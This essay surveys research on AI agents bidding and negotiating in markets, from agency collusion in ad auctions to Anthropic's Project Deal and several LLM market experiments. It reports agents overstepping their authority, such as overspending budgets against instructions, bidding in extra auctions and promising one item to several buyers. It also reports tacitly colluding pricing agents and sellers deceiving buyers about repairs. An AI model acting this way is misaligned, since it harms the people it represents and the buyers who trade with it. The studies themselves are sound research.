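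In September 2025 the European Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position by favouring its own ad exchange, AdX. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the buying tool Google Ads mainly placed bids on AdX and avoided competing exchanges. The law firm Loyens & Loeff dates the conduct back to at least 2014. The Commission ordered Google to end the practice and its conflicts of interest. The Commission's case was about harm to rival exchanges, but an agent that skips an exchange where the same space is cheaper also acts against the advertiser's interest.

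### One agency bidding for rivals

An advertiser can hire a marketing agency instead, but the agency may also bid for the advertiser's competitors. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) analyses what happens when an agency maximises its clients' combined surplus.

In the usual search auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. In their main example, five advertisers compete for four slots:

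| Value of a click to the advertiser | Clicks received | Bid when everyone bids separately | Bid when one agency represents the $5 and $3 advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20 | Above $3.15 | Above $2.80 |
| $4 | 10 | $3.15 | $2.80 |
| $3 | 5 | $2.30 | Just over $1.60 |
| $2 | 2 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $1 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Search engine's revenue | | $96 | $82 |

The agency cuts the $3 client's bid from $2.30 to just over $1.60. This client keeps its slot and still pays $1.60 a click, so it loses nothing. The independent $4 advertiser now pays $1.60 a click in the second slot instead of $2.30, so it has less reason to compete for the top slot and lowers its own bid to $2.80. At that price it would earn (4 − 2.80) × 20 = $24 in the top slot, the same as the (4 − 1.60) × 10 it earns in the second.

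The $5 client therefore saves 35 cents a click, or $7 in total. The independent advertiser also saves $7, although it hired no agency. The client whose bid the agency cut saves nothing, so its agent has acted in a competitor's interest, although the client loses nothing here.

If the agency wants its bids to look like ordinary competition, it has to bid $1.80 for the $3 client, and the search engine's revenue is $86. An agency that represents everyone except the $3 advertiser can cut revenue to $60 while still looking competitive. Competition between agencies does not reliably solve the problem. If one agency takes the top two of these four clients and another takes the bottom two, Decarolis and colleagues report revenue of $88, though their own formula seems to give $78. If each agency takes one client from the top pair and one from the bottom pair, no set of bids is stable, and the agencies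 may keep changing their bids.

### What happened when agencies merged

Real agencies might coordinate less well than this, or bring in enough new bidders to make up for it. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, looked at nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Intermediaries handled about three quarters of the slots sold, and most of the large agencies belonged to one of seven networks.

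The researchers used 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks between 2014 and 2017, rather than simply comparing markets with more and fewer agencies. That comparison would be misleading, because a keyword's popularity might affect both the number of agencies and the revenue. An acquisition affects many small keyword markets at once, and no single one of them is likely to have caused it.

They measured concentration by summing the squares of intermediaries' percentage shares of a market. A merger between intermediaries with 35 and 3.5 percent of a market raises this index by 245 points (2 × 35 × 3.5), which was also the average rise in the affected markets. They estimated that a rise of this size cut Google's revenue by 11.3 percent.

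The price per click also fell, but only by an estimated 3 percent or so for the same rise in concentration. The effects on search volume and the number of keywords were too uncertain to explain the rest of the fall in revenue. The revenue estimate leaves out Google's later responses, such as higher minimum prices.

Agencies can reduce competition by keeping rival clients out of the same auctions instead of changing their bids. They can show one client's ads in some districts and a rival's in others, or alternate between clients every 15 minutes. After acquisitions, clients bid less often on searches for rivals' brand names. Decarolis and Rovigatti say this is generally legal when the agency decides on its own, but advertisers may not agree among themselves to do it.

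Individual buyers could face the same problem with sniping services. *When Snipers Become Predators* compares JbidWatch, which runs on the bidder's own computer, with Cniper.com, whose central server could see many customers' maximum bids. If Ana and Ben both used the server, it could hold back Ben's $80 bid and let Ana have the camera at the $50 opening price. Ben would have lost to Ana anyway, and the service could let him win the seller's next camera the same way.

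### Why clients may not leave

The usual defence of all these arrangements is that a badly served client can go elsewhere. Decarolis and colleagues include this threat in their model, and in one example it protects a client. The auction uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which each advertiser pays the value that others lose because of its presence. An agency represents three of the five bidders and could raise their combined surplus from $650 to $655 by moving one client from the second slot to the third. That client would then get $145, but it could get $150 by leaving and bidding alone, so the agency has to keep it in the second slot.

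The threat works because everyone in the model knows everyone else's values, so the client can calculate the $150. A real client is more likely to compare its results with past ones. It would have earned $141 with no agency in the auction, so it might take $145 as a sign that the agency was doing well.

An advertiser using a platform's agent has a similar problem. In the example with a $10 target, if the platform secretly raises the minimum to $6, the average cost stays at $10 but the advertiser gets 180 sales instead of 200. The advertiser can only recognise the loss if it knows that 200 were available. It could find out by randomly assigning some regions to the platform's agent and the rest to another agent, then comparing sales.

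Advertisers do not seem to leave their agencies readily. When a network bought an agency, the agency's clients mostly stayed, even though the network might already represent their competitors. They may have stayed because they were satisfied. Advertisers who joined an agency went from paying about $4 a click to about $3, though some may have been overbidding before. Agency fees are around 17 percent of spending, so clicks that used to cost $100 would now cost $75, or about $88 with the fee. But for a client that already has an agency, the 3 percent price drop from a merger is small compared with the fee, and Decarolis and Rovigatti found no conclusive evidence on how much of the networks' savings reaches clients.

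Platforms now offer bidding tools that let advertisers do without an agency. In an article by the American Economic Association, Decarolis warns that this could be "quite dangerous" because it would help platforms keep their monopoly power. The advertiser would be replacing an agency that also works for its rivals with a tool that belongs to the seller.

### Project Deal

Even an agent with no conflict of interest can bargain badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the cost of this in trades of real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees traded their belongings through agents built on the company's Claude models. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the office's messaging system without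 consulting their principals, even during a bidding war.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one all-Opus market was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

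| | Difference when Opus represented someone instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

These are large differences for items with a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less certain than those for the number of deals, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was also better at finding keen buyers, some of its price advantage came from that rather than from haggling.

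People did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, if the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would pull the average in opposite directions and could cancel out.

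A better test is how people ranked their overall results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could easily arise by chance, but with so few people, Anthropic could have missed a real preference for Opus.

### Which instructions matter

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either.

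The agents did follow their instructions, since one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its principal had asked. They probably used the price limits to decide which deals to accept, while the instructions about tone mostly changed their wording. But people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also notes that other research has found larger effects from prompting.

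One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste from a short interview but had no information about what he owned. A stronger model might have made the same purchase, but the principal could have stopped it if he had glanced at the choice first.

The participants were volunteers who traded small sums with colleagues, using money from their employer, and they had little reason to exploit a rival's agent. One developer also supplied all the agents and ran the study. The results therefore cannot show whether a stronger model still wins against another company's model.

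### Negotiators tested against theory

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and a deal is worth less to both of them the longer they take.

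Unlike Project Deal, this game has a theoretical solution to compare the agents with. Perfectly rational negotiators would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, but they agreed 98.9 percent of the time. They captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before subtracting losses from delay, and 66.2 percent after.

The weaker models often accepted contracts that would lose money for their own side, although their instructions were to reject these. In each family, the weakest model was from an earlier generation.

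| Models | Negotiations ending in a loss-making contract |
|---|---|
| Weakest in each family | 19.2% |
| Middle | 0.6% |
| Strongest | 0.0% |

Buyers who overestimated their revenue made most of these mistakes. For example, a buyer who orders 40 units when demand averages 40 might expect to sell them all for $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300. But demand varies, and the buyer cannot sell more than 40 units in a good period to make up for a bad one. With the variation in this study, it would sell about 36 on average, take in $2,160 and lose $140. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for any agent built on a weaker model, and a simple program could do this calculation.

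The strongest models avoided such losses but still divided the surplus very differently. When each bargained against the other two companies' strongest models, they kept these shares:

| Model | Share of the surplus as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better, as in Project Deal. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Across companies, a model's general ability did not predict its share of the surplus well. Qwen3-Max created nearly all the available surplus in deals with copies of itself, but as a seller it let the buyer keep 91 percent.

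A seller's agent that gives away 91 percent of the surplus could be bad at bargaining, or its training could have made it too accommodating to the buyer. Liang and Xu cannot tell which explanation is correct. The seller loses the same amount either way, but a better bargaining strategy would only fix the first problem.

The patience figures in the prompt affected the split more than the choice of model did. They accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the study's main factors explained, though these factors explained only 15 percent of all the variation. With five of the nine models, buyers whose true cost of delay was low did better on average when they overstated that cost to their agent. As with the asking prices in Project Deal, the influential instruction was one that changed which offers the agent should accept.

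### What a person can detect at the last step

Suppose each of the four agents from the start of this section brings Ana its purchase for approval. She sees a price of $70, $81, $88 or $98, each for the right camera and below her $100 limit. If she compares the price only with what the camera is worth to her, she approves all four. Her veto lets her reject a purchase that would leave her worse off than not buying, but it doesn't show her whether a better deal was available.

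A user can notice when her agent buys a snowboard she already owns, and a profit check can catch the $2,300 contract. Neither would have helped the seller of the folding bike, who could have been happy with $38 without knowing that another agent would get $65. Anthropic could see the difference only because it sold the same bike in parallel markets.

It takes many purchases to tell which of two agents saves a buyer more. Suppose one agent saves $2.68 more per item than the other, and the prices of comparable items have a standard deviation of $10. By the standard sample-size formula, a buyer would need about 220 purchases with each agent, or 440 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An advertiser can collect that many results in an afternoon, but Ana, who makes fifty purchases a year, would need almost nine years.

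She can learn more from a single purchase by asking a second, unconnected agent to look for the same camera before she approves. If it finds one for $70, she knows that the $98 offer was poor, though not whether the first agent was disloyal or just missed the better offer. To judge loyalty, she would have to know who pays the first agent and whose other bids it handles, and she can ask about both before she gives it her maximum.

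## Markets in which many agents bid

Ana can choose her own agent, but not the agents it will meet. Suppose the camera is worth $100 to her and $60 to its owner, so a sale at any price in between creates $40 of surplus. If the two agents haggle until the listing expires, that surplus is lost and the market has been inefficient. If they agree on $95, the market has been efficient, but the seller gets $35 of the $40. One cause of such lopsided divisions is collusion, in which competitors hold prices away from the competitive level for their joint benefit. Learning software can end up doing this without any agreement.

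Economists tested the standard auction formats on people. Agents make different mistakes, so a format that works with human bidders may work better or worse when agents replace them.

### Smith's double auction with language models

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith reported that small groups of people trading in a double auction soon found the competitive price, although each knew only their own value or cost. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). Each market had eleven buyers with values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers with minimum prices over the same range. At the competitive price of $2.00, six pairs trade and total surplus is $7.50.

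A round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked a random trader, who could either improve on their own side's standing offer or accept the other side's. All 22 traders in a round used the same model, and each model played ten sets of five rounds.

| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Typical distance of prices from $2.00, round 1 and round 5 | Share of possible surplus, average of all rounds |
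|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20%, 16% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 28%, 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 25%, 28% | 70% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 12%, 4% | Not reported |

GPT-5.4's agents lost surplus because they usually improved an offer by one cent and rarely accepted one until the gap had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best asking price is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes about 100 turns, so a 300-turn round has time for three trades. Each step makes sense for the individual agent, because a one-cent improvement is enough to make its offer the best. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents.

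The market was symmetric, so a lasting departure from $2.00 reflects how a model behaves as a buyer or a seller. With GPT-5.4-mini, prices stayed above $2.00 in every round, which benefited the sellers. Over 90 percent of its sellers' price cuts were one cent, while nearly 40 percent of its buyers' increases were more than 25 cents. GPT-5.4's weakness was that whichever side made the second opening offer almost always started at its limit, so a buyer with a value of $2.75 would open at $2.75.

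The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare model sizes. A longer round might have produced more trades. People also sometimes trade inefficiently, as the asset-market experiment with optional agents showed.

### Rules that suit agents

Agents seem to do better when a procedure replaces haggling. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested this in markets without prices, such as one in which five job seekers and five companies each want one partner. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash made the decisions. A matching is stable if no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

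In one procedure, deferred acceptance, each job seeker submits a ranking of the companies and first applies to their top choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. Because a company can still replace an applicant it has kept, a job seeker loses nothing by listing their true favourite first.

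Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, they reached a stable match in at most 60 percent of trials in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings they did as well as deferred acceptance.

Agents submitted their true rankings 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for people in a similar experiment. Some agents named the procedure in their reasoning and recalled that honesty was the best strategy, so they may have been applying textbook knowledge. The Boston mechanism rewards lying because early acceptances are final, so an applicant can waste their first choice on a popular company. Agents often misreported their rankings under this mechanism and usually gained at other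 participants' expense.

Honesty also depended on how complicated the rules were. Under top trading cycles, another procedure in which honesty is the best strategy, Gemini's rate of truth-telling was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Across all the arrangements, agents reached an efficient match 60 percent of the time when the prompt described a job market and 67 percent when it described high-school admissions.

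Shah and colleagues compared models with people in standard auctions. The table shows how far the average bid was from the theoretical best, as a percentage of the average best bid. They reconstructed the human figures from published summaries, so small differences mean little.

| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 6% | 48% |
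| GPT-4o | 28% | 9% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 10% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 3% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 55% | 54% |

In second-price auctions, about two thirds of human bids are above the bidder's value, whereas 81 percent of GPT-4o's errors were bids below it. Because the second-highest bid sets the price, human errors tend to raise the seller's revenue and GPT-4o's tend to lower it.

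GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost perfectly when values were private. It still made mistakes when the item was worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, as with an oil lease. The highest bidder in such an auction is often the one who has overestimated the value most, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

GPT-5-mini also failed at the ascending clock auction, the format in which people make the fewest errors. When asked at each price whether it would stay or leave, it output its whole strategy instead and never completed the procedure. All five models are now at least a year old. They also bid in one-off auctions, which cannot reveal patterns that build up over thousands of rounds.

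### How bids can stay low without an agreement

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated such repeated auctions. Two agents bid for an advertising slot worth $1 to each of their principals, and each can bid from 5 to 95 cents in steps of 5. They use Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a score for each possible bid. The score Q(b) estimates what bidding b now will earn, including its effect on later earnings. After bidding b and earning r, the agent updates that score:

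Q(b) ← (1 − α)Q(b) + α[r + γ × (highest current score)]

The main simulations use a learning rate α of 0.05 and a weight on the future γ of 0.99. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. It updates only the score of the bid it made.

Across 1,000 runs of up to a million auctions each, the seller received 95 cents per slot under the second-price rule and an average of 24 cents under the first-price rule. The slot always went to someone who valued it at $1, so the low bids caused no loss of efficiency. The bidders' combined surplus was 5 cents under the second-price rule and 76 cents under the first-price rule.

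Low bids can persist in a first-price auction as follows:

1. Both agents are bidding 20 cents. Each wins half the time and earns 40 cents per auction on average.
2. Ana's agent happens to try 25 cents. It wins every time and earns 75 cents, so it switches to that bid.
3. Ben's agent now earns nothing at 20 cents. It tries other bids and may also settle on 25.
4. Both agents again win half the time, but they now average only 37.5 cents. Ana's agent last updated its score for 20 cents when both agents were bidding that amount, so 20 cents comes to look better than 25.
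5. Ana's agent goes back to 20 cents. If Ben's agent does the same at about that time, they are back where they started. Otherwise they keep searching.

Neither agent has a goal of cooperating with the other or punishing it, and the only record each keeps of past auctions is its scores. The bids don't fall all the way to the 5-cent minimum because an agent experimenting there can only try higher bids.

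Under the second-price rule, a bid of 95 cents in step 2 would win at the same price as a bid of 25, because Ben's bid sets the price. Ana's agent has no reason to lower its bid to just above Ben's, so the two rarely both return to low bids.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for why the second-price rule does better. Agents also bid competitively when the winner paid mostly the runner-up's bid and a little of their own. No bid is always best under that rule, which suggests that the second-price rule does not do better simply because it has such a bid. When the researchers started both second-price agents at 40 cents, the bids climbed back to the top, which suggests that a failure to discover low bids does not explain the high ones. Adding a third bidder to the first-price auction raised revenue but did not eliminate the low bids.

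These results look like the reverse of Kolumbus and Nisan's, in which regret-minimising agents bid competitively under the first-price rule and could leave prices low under the second-price rule. The results differ largely because Kolumbus and Nisan's agents see what every possible bid would have earned. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their Q-learners the same information, first-price revenue rose close to the competitive level. Another difference is that Kolumbus and Nisan found low second-price revenue between bidders with different values, whereas the Q-learners' principals valued the slot equally.

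*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) stresses that the evidence for low first-price revenue comes from specific versions of Q-learning, with both bidders using the same one. Real advertisers use different programs, and their values vary. The simulations therefore show that collusive prices can arise without an agreement, but not how often they do.

### Language models that avoid price wars

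Q-learners need long training, which has made some economists doubt that firms would use them to set prices. Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent was given both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales, and was told to maximise that firm's long-run profit. The prompts did not suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also software.

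GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level under both prompts tested. In one prompt, they were told not to take actions that would "undermine profitability", and in the other, that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were much higher under the first prompt, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. The firms' owners might not have expected either sentence to affect prices.

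The agents also wrote notes to themselves between periods, which Fish and colleagues used for a more direct test. They rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When a rival cut its price, agents responded with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, so undercutting would have been less profitable than it first appeared.

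The pricing results held in a 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents. Fish and colleagues report similar results in first-price auctions, where the agents are buyers and collusion means bidding low.

Struski and colleagues warn against treating every high price as collusion, because this assumes that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price. In their double auctions, GPT-5.4-mini's prices stayed too high even with eleven sellers, which clumsy bargaining could explain. Fish and colleagues provide stronger evidence of collusion because they also examine the response to price cuts and the effect of the planted notes. But their evidence comes mostly from markets with two firms, where a price cut is easy to notice and punish.

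A firm may still be held responsible if its agent keeps prices high. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### When sellers know more than buyers

Competition can also fail when prices are low. Say Ana's camera breaks, and only the repair shop can tell whether it needs a small repair, which costs the shop $20, or a big one, which costs $60. Both are equally likely. The big repair fixes either fault, and a working camera is worth $100 to Ana. Two shops post these prices:

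| | Small repair | Big repair | What pays the shop best | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $30 | $70 | Either repair, since both earn it $10 | $50 |
| Shop B | $30 | $50 | Always the small repair, since the big one loses $10 | $20 |

Shop A has no reason to cheat. Shop B looks cheaper, but half the time Ana would pay $30 and still have a broken camera. A careful buyer would compare the shops' profit margins as well as their prices.

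In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at prices. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers over 16 rounds. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules, and the amounts here are ten times those in Erlei and Meub's study. The first four rows of the table describe markets in which buyers could not check which repair they had received or recognise a seller from an earlier round.

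| | People | GPT-5.1, no added goal | GPT-5.1 sellers told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Big faults that got only a small repair | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Average profit per seller | $23.60 | $20.40 | −$0.10 |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 13% | 47% | 89% |
| Share achieved when buyers could check the repair | 34% | 9% | 75% |

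Without checks, the agents' market achieved more of the possible gains than the human one, even though its sellers cheated almost every time. Prices were lower, and slightly more buyers took part. But the buyers concentrated on the cheapest seller and did little to punish cheating.

Letting buyers check the repair helped people a great deal, because a seller could no longer charge for a big repair after doing a small one. But it made the market with ordinary GPT-5.1 agents less efficient, since sellers could still do the small repair when a camera needed the big one. A rule that required sellers to fix the fault worked better. In markets that met only once, every buyer took part under this rule, and the remaining overcharging only moved money from buyers to sellers.

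Fair sellers made the market far more efficient, but without checks they earned nothing for their principals. When buyers could check the repair, fair sellers earned $8.50 on average and ordinary ones $6.90, so a seller might accept fair instructions if buyers could check. But every seller in a market had the same instructions, so the study does not show how one fair seller would do among sellers who cheat.

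### Why one principal cannot correct the market

Ana can sometimes avoid the market's mistakes in her own trades. In the GPT-5.4 double auction, if she values the item at $3.00 and a seller is asking $2.50, she can accept and gain 50 cents while the others continue to haggle. This also helps the seller, much as the Delegate's offers may have helped players who did not use it. But she can secure only one trade per round this way, because each trader is limited to one.

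In the first-price advertising auction, the advertiser has no reason to override her agent. When both agents bid 20 cents, hers earns an average of 40 cents per auction. If she overrode it and bid 95 cents, she would win every auction but earn only 5 cents each time. The seller would benefit only while she kept bidding that much.

In other markets, all the principals would prefer the same alternative to the outcome they get, but none can bring it about alone. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) give an invented example in which two firms choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but gives firm 2 more bargaining power. The table lists firm 1's payoff first, then firm 2's.

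| | Firm 1: costly model | Firm 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: costly model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: costly model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each firm therefore ends up with 3.90, although both would do better with costly models and no tool. Firm 1's payoff falls to 2.51 if it alone switches to the costly model, and firm 2's falls to 2.24 if it alone switches and drops the tool.

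A final veto would not help either firm, because both gain from the contract and would lose that gain by rejecting it. They chose their agents before the negotiation began, and a better outcome would require both to choose differently.

### Changing the rules

An auctioneer can change the auction for all the agents at once. If the auctioneer is worried about low first-price bids, the simplest change is to tell bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won. In the Q-learning example, Ana's agent would then learn that 20 cents loses whenever Ben's agent bids 25, and it would lower its outdated score for 20. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions. The seller has a good reason to adopt this rule because it gains from the higher bids.

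The same information might help more sophisticated agents collude. With two bidders, the lowest bid that would have won reveals the rival's bid, and the language-model agents that kept prices high could see each other's prices. A seller should therefore test a feedback rule on the kinds of agents that bid in its auctions.

The auction format should be tested in the same way. The second-price rule stopped the Q-learners' low bids, but Kolumbus and Nisan's agents can pay too little under it. The way the rule is described can also affect bids. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed second-price bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out of an auction with a rising price, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid closer to their values. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, but its bids were already close to its value.

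Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator that influences which agents people deploy. In their contract example, a platform could ban the price tool. Both firms would then use cheap models, and their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. A fee for using the tool would have the same effect. Firm 2 gains only 0.05 from the tool when both models are cheap, so any fee above that would make it drop the tool, and no one would pay the fee.

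A mediator can also recommend choices. Suppose two firms' agents need a common message format. Firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3 if both use ordinary language, and the payoffs are reversed if both use a structured format. Each loses 2 if the formats differ. The mediator can flip a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both firms. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average if both follow it. A platform that knows more about its users than the firms do could also influence the firms' choices by deciding what information to share.

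Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a ban can block useful tools, that fees need someone able to collect them, and that some markets may correct themselves. Mediation can also leave someone worse off. Banning the price tool lowers firm 2's payoff by 0.05, although it raises firm 1's by 0.72, more than enough for firm 1 to compensate firm 2.

The result also depends on whose payoffs the mediator counts. In the advertising auction, a mediator that counted only the bidders' payoffs would leave the low bids alone. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including outsiders whom the mediation affects, which here would mean the seller. But the slot is worth $1 to either bidder, so the total surplus is $1 at any price, and a mediator that maximised the total would have no reason to prefer a price of 95 cents to one of 24 cents. Somebody would first have to decide what division is fair. If the ad exchange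 is the mediator and takes a share of the price, it has an interest in that decision.

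## When an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy one camera for up to $100. Two suitable cameras are on sale in separate auctions that close in the same minute. The agent bids in both and wins one for $81 and the other for $84. Each bid was for the right model and below her limit, but Ana now owes $165 for two cameras when she wanted only one.

An agent's authority is what its principal has permitted it to do. The auction site applies a different test, and accepts any bid that comes from a valid account and beats the current price. The law then decides whether Ana owes the money. The answers can differ:

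| Event | Did Ana permit it? | Does the site accept the bid? | Does Ana owe the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent wins one camera for $81 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her agent wins a second camera for $84 | No | Yes | Very probably, under US law |
| Her agent tries to bid on a site that blocks agents | Yes | No | No |
| A stranger steals her password and wins a camera | No | Yes | Probably not |

The second camera is a hard case because neither bid was wrong by itself. Ana would have been happy with either camera alone.

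An agent can also exceed its authority while serving its principal well. Suppose each camera would cost $81 and the agent has an even chance of winning each auction. If it bids in one, Ana's average surplus is $9.50. If it bids in both and a spare camera is worthless to her, she loses $6 on average, because one time in four she pays $162 for $100 of value. But if she could resell the spare for $70, bidding in both would earn her $11.50 on average. The agent might calculate this correctly and bid in both auctions, even though Ana never agreed to that.

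The risk grows with the number of auctions. An agent that bids in five auctions, with a 30 percent chance of winning each, has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one camera and a 47 percent chance of getting two or more.

### Spending over the limit

The simplest way for an agent to exceed its authority is to pay more than it was allowed to. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine language models negotiated the prices of real products, such as electronics and cars, and each model both bought from and sold to all the others. The researchers told buyers to reject any price above their budget, which ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost.

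Buyers broke this rule at rates from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The rate for OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator in the study, was 2.73 percent. Sellers sold below cost, the equivalent mistake, at rates from 0.31 to 7.91 percent.

Agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. GPT-4o-mini closed relatively few deals, which may help explain its low overspending rate. All nine models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

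A fixed cap can prevent overspending, but a $100 limit on each purchase would not have stopped the second camera, which cost $84.

### One item, several buyers

A seller's agent can make the same mistake as Ana's agent by promising one item to two people. *BazaarBench* looked for this and other failures in three simulated second-hand markets. In each market, 100 agents, all running on the same model, spent 30 simulated days trading items from a public sample of eBay listings. For each test, the researchers copied a market as it stood on day 30, switched 20 of its agents to the model being tested, and let trading continue for seven more days. They tested five models with three sets of instructions in all three markets, for a total of 45 tests.

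Under the ordinary instructions, agents had to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. A second version added requirements to make three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, with a $400 debt due at the end of the five days. Under a third version, agents were to exploit other traders, for example by listing things they did not have.

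The researchers looked for six types of failure. The table adds up the attempts by all five tested models:

| Failure | Ordinary instructions | With deadlines | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
| Listing an item the seller does not have | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
| Confirming a deal too early, such as before delivery | 188 | 202 | 284 |
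| Mishandling private information or moving a deal off the platform | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
| Making false claims about reputation | 26 | 40 | 37 |

More than a third of the privacy attempts counted under ordinary instructions were photos that agents sent without choosing the privacy option, so the total is less alarming than it looks.

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. A GPT-5.5 seller with a single tablet promised it to one buyer for $27 and offered it to another as a backup four hours later. When the second buyer accepted, the agent wrote that this was "a potential double sale situation which is problematic" but confirmed both sales. A GPT-5.4-mini seller relisted a charger it had already sold, and three buyers agreed to pay $10.67 for it. The agent then sent counteroffers to three more buyers.

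Sellers could see their existing deals, but the market did not mark an item as promised or sold. Under ordinary instructions, tested agents saw two or more accepted deals for the same listing on 207 occasions, and on 34 of these they accepted or countered another offer. The researchers deliberately left sellers to keep track of their own promises, as people do on informal marketplaces. A platform that reserved an item as soon as its seller accepted an offer would prevent many of these failures, whatever model the seller used.

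### Deadlines and orders to cheat

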